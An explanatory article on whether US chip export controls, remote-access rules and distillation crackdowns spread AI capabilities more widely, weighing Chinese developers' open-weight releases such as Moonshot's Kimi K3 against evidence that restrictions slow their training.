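# When restrictions or higher costs on AI developers spread their capabilities more widely

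## What the claim says, and which restrictions are in force

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up working under those restrictions, released Kimi K3, a language model that beat leading American systems on some tests. Three days later the company stopped taking new subscribers because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reports that on 27 July Moonshot put the trained model online for developers to download, alter and run on their own chips.

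Episodes like this one are the basis for the claim that restricting AI developers, or raising their costs, can leave a capability in more hands than it would otherwise have reached. A restriction is a rule or refusal that denies a developer inputs, customers or markets, such as a chip export control or an order to suspend a model. A forced cost increase is one the developer did not choose, caused by a tariff, a fee, a shortage or a legal duty. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes one example, the 25 per cent tariff that Washington charges on certain chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Diffusion is growth in the number of actors able to use a capability, whoever supplies it.

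The claim compares the number of actors who can use a capability under the restriction with the number who could have used it had the restriction never existed. The restriction has spread the capability only if the first number is larger, and the excess is called unintended diffusion if those who imposed the restriction did not seek it. A rise over time is weak evidence for the claim, since AI models were spreading fast anyway.

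K3 shows how hard the comparison is to make. When Moonshot launched the model, it had already described it as open and set a date for the full release, as Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so the overload that followed cannot have prompted the decision. A chronic shortage of chips might have shaped the plan months earlier. But Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says he wants to win users by being more open and more widely available than American rivals. And in Republic World's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, attributes the overload mainly to Moonshot's failure to foresee K3's popularity, while granting that it lacked the chips for the surge. If Moonshot would have published K3 even with all the chips it wanted, the controls added nothing to the model's spread, however many people download it.

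Arguments about the claim also tend to run together three different outcomes.

A restricted developer may find substitutes for what it has lost. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, adapted its V4 model to Huawei chips, though The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* notes that the company did not specify whether it had also trained V4 on chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. The substitute can also be a method. Economists call it induced innovation when an input becomes scarce or expensive and people respond by inventing ways to use less of it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* relays the argument that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model was an example, because its algorithmic changes got more out of limited hardware, but adds that developers with more chips can adopt the same techniques and build something bigger. Substitution helps the developer continue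 its work, but it spreads the capability to others only if the developer sells the substitute or publishes the method.

The developer's work may reach more people, as K3 did when Moonshot put it online. The claim is about this outcome, called diffusion.

The developer's users may instead switch to another supplier. The leakage rate is the share of a restricted supplier's lost use that moves to unrestricted suppliers. For example, if a company loses 100 million queries a day and unrestricted rivals pick up 40 million of them, leakage is 40 per cent. High leakage can defeat a restriction meant to stop the use. Leakage alone isn't diffusion, because the same users have much the same capability from a different seller, but it can lead to diffusion if the extra business lets the new seller reach people whom nobody served before.

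### Compute, weights and access

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months if the model is large. Serving is answering users afterwards, and it takes more compute with every user. A developer's serving capacity is the compute it has available for this. Moonshot evidently found enough compute to train K3 and then ran short of serving capacity. DeepSeek hit a similar limit with V4. Baptista reports for Reuters that the larger Pro version can cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version, which DeepSeek put down to "constraints in high-end compute capacity".

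A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the weights of Moonshot's K3 at roughly 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running one copy takes at least ten of them. Most K3 users will therefore rely on hosted access, in which a provider runs the model on its own machines and can monitor or cut off use. Anthropic offered its Fable 5 model only through hosted access, so it could switch the model off worldwide at short notice after a US order in June 2026. Moonshot can close its own service, but it cannot recall K3 from other companies that host a copy.

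Capability lag is how many months a model or group of models trails the best one available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, thought K3 had cut the Chinese lag to weeks. The lag depends on the task. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 on 41 software vulnerabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance from them. Still, the release of K3 spread some near-frontier abilities but not others.

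Developers can shorten a lag by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation, according to VOA.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, has repeatedly widened its rules to close gaps in earlier ones. Its first rule covered Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a variant that stayed under the limits, until the October 2023 revision covered that too. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* sets out the revised test, which is based on total processing performance (TPP), roughly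 a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more whose TPP is high enough relative to its area. This density test stops buyers from combining many small chips to match one banned chip.

The 2022 and 2023 rules also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and BIS tightened those restrictions again in December 2024. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* describes the package, which brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US jurisdiction and added over 140 names to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need special licences to receive US goods. In 2026 the issues were who owns the buyer and where the chips are located. Rosenbaum and Levitt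 (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, summarise guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers the November rule on overseas data centres. Between these steps, the US government also allowed some sales to resume.

| Date | What the measure restricted | Standing in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of top AI chips such as the H100, and support for advanced chipmaking there | In force, as amended | Rhodium Group |
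| October 2023 | The H800 and other chips that had stayed under the first limits, and chipmaking equipment | In force; BIS has eased licensing for the H200 and similar chips | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | More chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and over 140 more entities | In force | Mondaq, Rhodium Group |
| January 2025 (Diffusion Framework) | AI chips worldwide, with caps for most countries, and the weights of advanced closed models | BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026 | Holland & Knight |
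| April 2025 | Sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits | Reversed in summer 2025 | National Law Review |
| January 2026 | H200 sales to China, now open to case-by-case licensing under conditions | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | AsiaOne |
| 31 May 2026 (guidance) | Advanced chips for Chinese-owned subsidiaries in any country | In force | Rosenbaum and Levitt |
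| 19 November 2026 | Chips for data centres anywhere that give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP of remote computing; chips bound for five more countries and the United Arab Emirates | In force; some existing providers need permission by 17 February 2027 | Holland & Knight, VOA |

The May 2025 withdrawal of the Framework consisted only of a press release and an instruction not to enforce it, and the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Framework's control on model weights covered only closed models, so that control never applied to a developer that published its weights.

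These rules are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers actually have. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for selling the H200: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, buyers must run compliance checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped without giving a reason. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, had been holding up imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting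 for permission to enter. The Chinese government had also discouraged purchases of the earlier H20 after Washington reversed its ban, and production ended in late August 2025, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. Some of the scarcity is therefore the result of Chinese policy, and an analysis that attributes all of it to American controls will overstate their effect.

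Companies could also get round the rules. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent dates from November 2023, and the Diffusion Framework moved it to a different provision. BIS then stopped enforcing the Framework. Quartz (2026) reports that this decision created a loophole, which Chinese companies may have used to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed, but its guidance let data centres keep using chips that had arrived without a licence.

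Renting was simpler still. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent computing power in a data centre abroad, and BIS had advised that selling such a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas centres more heavily than other Chinese developers do. The new ceiling of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, and analysts expect it to delay the largest training runs. White House officials have also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware. So the developer in the opening case was short of chips in July 2026, but it is not publicly known how short it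 was or how much of the shortage came from American rules.

### Measures of diffusion

Nobody has counted the actors who can use a given AI capability. Analysts count indirect signs of access instead, and the National Law Review has collected most of the figures in common use as of mid-2026.

Download counts are the easiest evidence of use to find, but they are weak evidence. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has passed one billion downloads. Automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, a company may download a model once and serve ten thousand staff, and a person who downloads K3 cannot run it without ten H200s. Forks, the copies of a project that other developers make in order to change it, are even weaker evidence, because making one takes a click and many are never changed.

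Derivative models are more informative, because each one shows that someone has used compute to train a published model further. Qwen is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That figure counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a bank's working system, and it leaves out derivatives that companies build but don't publish.

Chinese models account for roughly 61 per cent of the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Tokens measure how much models are used, not who has them, so a few heavy automated users can shift the total without anyone new gaining access. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheap new one. The count also omits everyone who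 goes straight to a model developer's own service or runs a model in-house.

Adoption by governments is rarer and easier to verify. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. But more than a third of the national projects that start from open weights use American models, so the trend is not only toward Chinese ones. Governments also announce projects well before anyone uses them, and a count of projects does not measure how many officials or citizens rely on the resulting models.

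All of these figures were recorded with the restrictions in force. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 per cent after January 2025, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the chip controls from the growth a good, cheap model would have had without them. Separating the two requires a comparison between developers under more and less pressure, or between the years before and after a rule.

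Analysts disagree about what such a comparison would find. Some hold that a developer under pressure shares more of its work or loses users to rivals, so the capability spreads more widely. Others hold that restriction mainly slows the developer down and leaves it with less to share. Still others think that developers open their models for other reasons, such as winning users from established rivals, and would do so with or without the restriction.

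## The case that scarcity pushes developers to give their models away

Amit Kumar, writing in The Hindu in July 2026, treats training as a stock problem, because a developer has to gather the chips only once, and serving as a flow problem, because each new user adds to the chips needed. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) applies this distinction to chip controls. A Chinese laboratory can assemble enough chips for one training run from stockpiles, domestic production and the grey market. A mass-market service may need ten to a hundred times as many, and companies like OpenAI and Meta have around a million chips for serving. A laboratory under controls can therefore finish a strong model but lack the chips to sell it as a mass-market service. Moonshot seems to have been in that position with Kimi K3, which it trained on Nvidia chips including the restricted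 Blackwell generation, according to three people who spoke to The Information.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, companies with more computing hardware can run the model for users. In mid-2025, The Economist called open releases "an end-run round hardware bans", since Hugging Face can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot easily get. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a similar argument about K3 from Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution. He thinks publishing the weights lets Moonshot use data centres that other companies have already paid for. He expected big hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 while Moonshot went on selling its own subscriptions.

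The Economist says that limited access to chips accounts for the Chinese devotion to open releases, but Chan says only that it makes publishing more attractive, and that the controls do not fully explain the practice. A few days later, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) attributed the Chinese models' success to low prices and the control they give users, and did not name chip scarcity as a cause.

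Scarcity might also encourage sharing by making duplicated work more expensive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips "likely incentivized" many of the efficient methods that Chinese laboratories went on to publish, and that laboratories embraced openness because it let them build on each other's models instead of training from scratch. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that cost less than $300,000 to develop from the company's earlier V3. R1 shows what a developer can save by reusing a model, whoever made it, but V3 was DeepSeek's own, so this isn't an example of one laboratory building on another's work. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives a better example. ByteDance built a small video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and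 it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

This version of the argument is incomplete. A laboratory short of chips gains from other laboratories' releases whether or not it publishes anything itself, so the saving gives it a reason to want others to be open but no direct reason to be open itself. The argument also needs something like reciprocity to explain why the laboratory would publish its own work. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares the arrangement to a study group, in a remark that Kotasthane and his co-authors quote.

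According to Luong, the Chinese government, a latecomer short of compute, chose open models to spread AI through the economy without depending on foreign suppliers. She leaves it "an open question" whether the approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, the chip controls in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November. Open-weight models became prominent soon after both, so the timing doesn't settle the question either.

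Even the threat of a restriction could lead a developer to publish its model before any restriction takes effect. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Egypt Independent that if Washington sanctioned an entire Chinese company, other people could at least keep using products based on its open models. Customers who worry about sanctions may be more willing to build on such a model, which would give the developer a reason to release it.

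### A small model of the release decision

The argument about serving capacity is easier to check with numbers, and the ones here are invented. Let D be the number of users who want the model at its current price, C the number the developer can serve, and m its margin per user after serving costs. Let s be the share of users who leave for other hosts once the weights are public.

With closed weights, the developer serves min(C, D), the smaller of its capacity and its demand. After it publishes, (1 − s)D users still want to buy from it. It loses sales only if those users are too few to fill the machines it was filling before:

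Sales lost by publishing = max(0, min(C, D) − (1 − s)D)

Suppose D = 100 and s = 0.4, so 60 users stay loyal. The table compares three developers that differ only in capacity.

| Capacity (C) | Developer's users before publishing | Developer's users after publishing | Income lost if m = $1 | Income lost if m = $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | $40 | $10 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | $20 | $5 |
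| 50 | 50 | 50 | $0 | $0 |

The developer with a capacity of 50 loses no sales because it was already turning away 50 users. Forty users leave, but the remaining 60 are still enough to fill its capacity. In general, a developer loses no sales by publishing if it is already turning away at least the share s of its demand.

A developer will publish its model's weights if it expects to gain more than it loses. The gains might be reputation, recruits or improvements made by outsiders. With a capacity of 100, these gains must be worth more than $40, whereas with a capacity of 50 any gain is enough. The shortage therefore removes a reason to keep the weights closed, but the developer still needs a reason to publish them. Kotasthane and his co-authors reject the view that scarcity drives open releases, but they concede that limits on serving may remove one source of friction.

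Even if scarcity leads a developer to publish its model, more people may not end up with it. Suppose a chip control cuts the number of users a developer can serve from 100 to 50, and the developer publishes the weights as a result. It serves 50 users and other hosts serve 40, while ten still wait. Without the control, it would have kept the weights closed and served all 100. The control spreads the capability only if the release reaches people outside the original 100. Other hosts might charge less or sell in countries where the developer does not, and organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company might run the model themselves. These outcomes are plausible for a good open model, but they depend on what happens after the release.

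A forced cost increase works differently because it reduces what a developer loses by publishing but also leaves it less able to afford that loss. If a tariff or more expensive electricity cuts the margin from $1 to $0.25, the developer with a capacity of 100 loses $10 by publishing, down from $40. But its income with closed weights also falls from $100 to $25, and publishing would reduce that to $15. If it has $20 of training costs to repay, it can cover them only by keeping the weights closed.

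The economic model leaves out several things, most importantly that rival hosts push down the price. They didn't pay to train the AI model, so they can charge little more than the cost of running it, and the developer may have to match them. If competition cuts the margin from $1 to $0.60, the developer with a capacity of 50 keeps its machines full, but its earnings fall from $50 to $30. The earnings of the developer with a capacity of 100 fall from $100 to $36. Publishing now costs the constrained developer $20 instead of nothing, which is still less than the $64 the other developer loses.

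The model also assumes that a developer with too many customers makes them wait, but it could raise its price instead. If it charged enough to bring demand down to 50, it would have no waiting customers to replace the 40 per cent of users who left, so it would lose 20 sales, each at the new higher margin. Moonshot did charge a lot by Chinese standards. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, against $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, though Anthropic's Fable cost $50. Demand for Moonshot's subscriptions still exceeded its capacity, so its prices had not removed the queue.

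A developer short of machines can use other companies' hardware without publishing its weights, by licensing them to a cloud provider for a share of the revenue. Scarcity therefore explains publication only if licensing is harder for Chinese developers, for example because foreign customers distrust them or because a partner might leak the weights.

Publishing a model is permanent, even if the shortage that prompted it lasts only weeks. If the developer with a capacity of 50 doubles it while the model is still selling, it starts to lose the $40 that it avoided at first. This matters less where models go out of date within months, and a developer can always keep its next model closed. At the national level, Kumar similarly thinks Beijing will probably go on sharing models until it overcomes its chip and serving bottlenecks, according to *Behind China's AI gift, a constraint*, WorldPing's summary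 of his article.

Kotasthane and his co-authors raise a harder objection. If scarcity were the main cause, developers with plenty of compute would keep their models closed and those with little would publish theirs. But Alibaba has the largest cloud infrastructure in China and publishes more than anyone else there, while some start-ups with fewer chips tried to keep their models closed. Alibaba may publish partly because it can rent machines to people who run Qwen themselves, and so keeps some of the income that would be lost in the economic model. That commercial reason for openness would apply without any chip controls.

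### Evidence of serving shortages

The model gives its striking result only if developers turn users away, and several Chinese developers have. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was so slow that the company acknowledged the complaints on X within days. The Economist linked the slowness to the loss of Nvidia's H20, which had been the preferred chip for serving models in China until the US government stopped its sale there in April 2025. It also cited a report that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid the same problem.

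Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had more customers than it could serve after it released the open-weight GLM-4.7 in December 2025. It capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the earlier number, according to an Asia Society commentary, which adds that DeepSeek's service often degrades under load. The commentary argues for tighter chip controls, so its author has a reason to emphasise the strain. Still, a cap on sales is better evidence of strain than slow service, because a company that refuses paying customers gives up income.

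The clearest case is Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscriptions after launching K3. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that the company reserved all its available compute for existing subscribers. "Our GPUs are feeling it", Moonshot wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the company promised to reopen places gradually and split its subscription into one membership for programming and another for everything else, to spread the load more evenly.

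Moonshot also said that demand had far exceeded its projections. That makes the case weaker evidence about motive, because a developer decides whether to publish based on the demand it expects. If Moonshot had expected to have enough machines for K3, publishing would have looked costly when it announced the plan. But after the K2 episode a year earlier, it may have assumed that it would always be short of machines. Its projections aren't public, so it isn't possible to say which.

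Kotasthane and his co-authors doubt that there is a general shortage. They attribute DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025 to bad planning for a sudden surge in demand, and they cite reports that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity for serving models. Luong's paper supports them by reporting that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local governments offered cheap power, were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. But idle machines in Inner Mongolia are of little use to Moonshot unless they have the memory and connections to run a model as large as K3. China could have a surplus of older or badly placed chips while its leading laboratories lacked suitable ones. The shortages also recurred at different companies over eighteen months, which is hard to explain by one misjudgement.

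The shortages look real, at least for the most popular models, but it is much less certain that they caused the releases. Each company ran short while serving a model it had already published or promised to publish, and none is on record as giving lack of capacity as its reason for publishing. Moonshot was still keeping its models closed in March 2024, seventeen months after the first chip controls. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said then that publishing a leading model would "very likely be irrational". The controls had not changed his mind by then, though Moonshot may not yet have had more customers than it could serve.

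### A legal reason to publish

A restriction can also favour publication if it covers private models and exempts public ones, as the Diffusion Framework of January 2025 did. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and BIS would normally refuse. An exception covered recipients in a group of close allies. The control also applied to some models made abroad, namely those trained on hardware under US control, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

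Published weights needed no licence. A company that wanted to place a large model in an Indian data centre, for example, could apply for a licence and expect a refusal, or it could publish the weights and let anyone there download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, so each time someone released a stronger open model, the closed models below it would become exempt too.

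One aim of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was to reduce the risks from unchecked proliferation of the most advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but CSIS thought it might do the opposite. The Framework limited most countries outside the allied group to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, unless individual companies qualified for more, and was meant to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier. CSIS called open models an "escape hatch" for them and expected China to benefit as the most prolific publisher of such models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* makes the broader point that open weights let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence.

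Nobody had time to find out whether the exemption would change developers' behaviour. Companies did not have to comply with the licensing rules until 15 May 2025, and BIS abandoned enforcement two days earlier, so no developer ever had to choose between seeking a licence under the rule and publishing. Some might have made plans during the four months' notice, but a release in that period could have had many other causes.

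The rule would also have affected few developers at first. In Luong's comparison of the largest models of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, less than a sixth of the threshold, while Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10^26. So the leading Chinese developers had no licence requirement to avoid by publishing their models. The American companies above the threshold could still serve foreign customers from machines in the United States, and those with enough machines to meet demand would have lost sales by publishing. The exemption might have had more influence later, once developers with less to lose from publishing were training models above the threshold.

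## The case that restriction slows developers and leaves less to spread

The opposing view is that restriction takes effect during training. A developer without enough chips builds weaker models or builds them later, so it has less to share. The argument from serving capacity instead assumes that the developer has already trained a good model and lacks the machines to serve it.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, makes this case, arguing that AI gets cheaper with or without chip controls. Over twelve years, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. On that trend, somebody was going to produce a much cheaper model. DeepSeek's report that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million is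 therefore weak evidence for the conclusion some people drew from it, that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient.

A chip shortage also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Laboratories try many designs before a final training run and discard most of them, and every trial uses chips. A shortage therefore gives engineers more reason to save compute but fewer chances to test ways of saving it. RAND adds that if having less compute led to better research, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field, and they don't. This is a good argument against the view that less compute is always better, but it leaves open whether a moderate shortage helps a laboratory as well equipped as DeepSeek, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began.

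RAND describes the controls as a constraint that accumulates, not an absolute barrier, and the eight-month figure roughly indicates the lag this could produce. If only efficiency improves, a developer with half the leader's compute needs eight months to match the leader's current model, and one with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 months. On Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, which would imply a lag of about 40 months, but current estimates are all under a year. The comparison is crude because it applies a twelve-year average to one pair of models. Still, either extra compute helps less than the argument assumes, or Chinese developers make up the difference in other ways, such as by adopting published methods or using distillation.

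Controls also need time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that the delay is usually one to two years, because chips bought before a rule keep working after it. By that estimate, the October 2023 rule should have had its full effect by late 2025, yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Supporters of the controls can answer that Moonshot was renting chips abroad. That may well be right, but if they attribute every success to another gap in the rules, no success can count against their view. A better test is whether developers slow down when they lose access to good chips.

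The effect also depends on which chips developers lose. Somala, writing when China could still buy Nvidia's H20, thought the controls hurt training much more than serving models to users. Serving depends heavily on memory, so chips too old to train a leading model can still be used for it. A developer without enough chips to serve users loses less by publishing a finished model, but one that lacks training chips may have no new model to publish.

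DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). American rules were only part of the cause. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, and days earlier Beijing had warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The episode is good evidence that inferior chips delay releases, but it doesn't show how much of the delay the US controls caused.

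### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that BIS introduced in November 2026 should provide a cleaner test, because it closes Chinese developers' main legal route to chips they could not buy, which was to buy computing time from data centres abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how that route developed. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention selling that entity computing time. Demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply Chinese customers remotely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

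BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts serving such customers after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, so data centres can keep some Chinese customers.

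The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to several that share their workloads over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer at the threshold would need roughly 15 to 25 months to repeat the 1.5 × 10^25 operations that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max with 16-bit numbers, or about half as long with 8-bit numbers. This estimate is based on 12 million TPP being 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, and on Somala's report that chips typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of full speed in training. A developer could still use compute at the threshold for experiments and smaller models.

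AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each of a data centre's Chinese customers or to all of them together. If BIS counts them together, the limit is tighter still, because a centre with several Chinese tenants will reach it much sooner.

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to BIS guidance of 1 December reported by VOA. AnJie Broad stresses that applying by then is not enough. The full effect on existing rentals may therefore not appear until after February, and will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

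It will also depend on whether the rule survives. BIS now says its earlier rules already covered some of these rentals, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS (2026) says the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

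### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The reports of delays so far come mainly from unnamed sources. Reuters published the most detailed account on 26 November, and The Business Times also ran it as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but was behind schedule. One of them said the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

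Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a single person with knowledge of its operations, the company expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The same person thought K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

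GLM-5.5 was already late, but K4 would not have been due until about January 2027, so its delay is only a prediction. The prediction also assumes that Moonshot loses all overseas access. Moonshot has been looking for more computing power in Europe, though the rule applies there too if the chips fall under US control and the volume exceeds the threshold. The Business Times cites a report in The Information that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

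GLM-5.5's delay in November is weak evidence about the new rule's effect, because the rule had been in force for only a week. A person who spoke to Reuters blamed the existing delay partly on safeguards against distillation and mentioned the chip rule as a cause of further delay, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai's users have lost less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

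### Why blocking distillation slows open releases

Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's answers without having the compute that produced the stronger model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges in which it suspected Chinese developers of distilling Claude, according to The Business Times, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. The count is Anthropic's own and does not measure how much any model improved. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes to its architecture, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

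If the accusations are correct, some of the capabilities of closed American models have been reaching the public indirectly, because a Chinese developer trains on those models' answers and publishes the resulting weights for others to download. When an American company blocks this distillation, the Chinese developer has less capability to publish. This is also a restriction, though imposed by a company rather than a government.

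Kyle Chan told VOA that the two restrictions affect different stages of development. Efforts to block distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and produces the updates between major releases. Limits on remote computing mainly affect pretraining, the long initial run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. A developer facing only one restriction could partly compensate, for example by improving an old model while its next flagship was delayed, but this is harder when both apply.

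Developers may also find other models to distill from. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, but that the safeguards had still slowed its work. If so, restrictions would have to cover most strong models to have their full effect.

### How far open models trail

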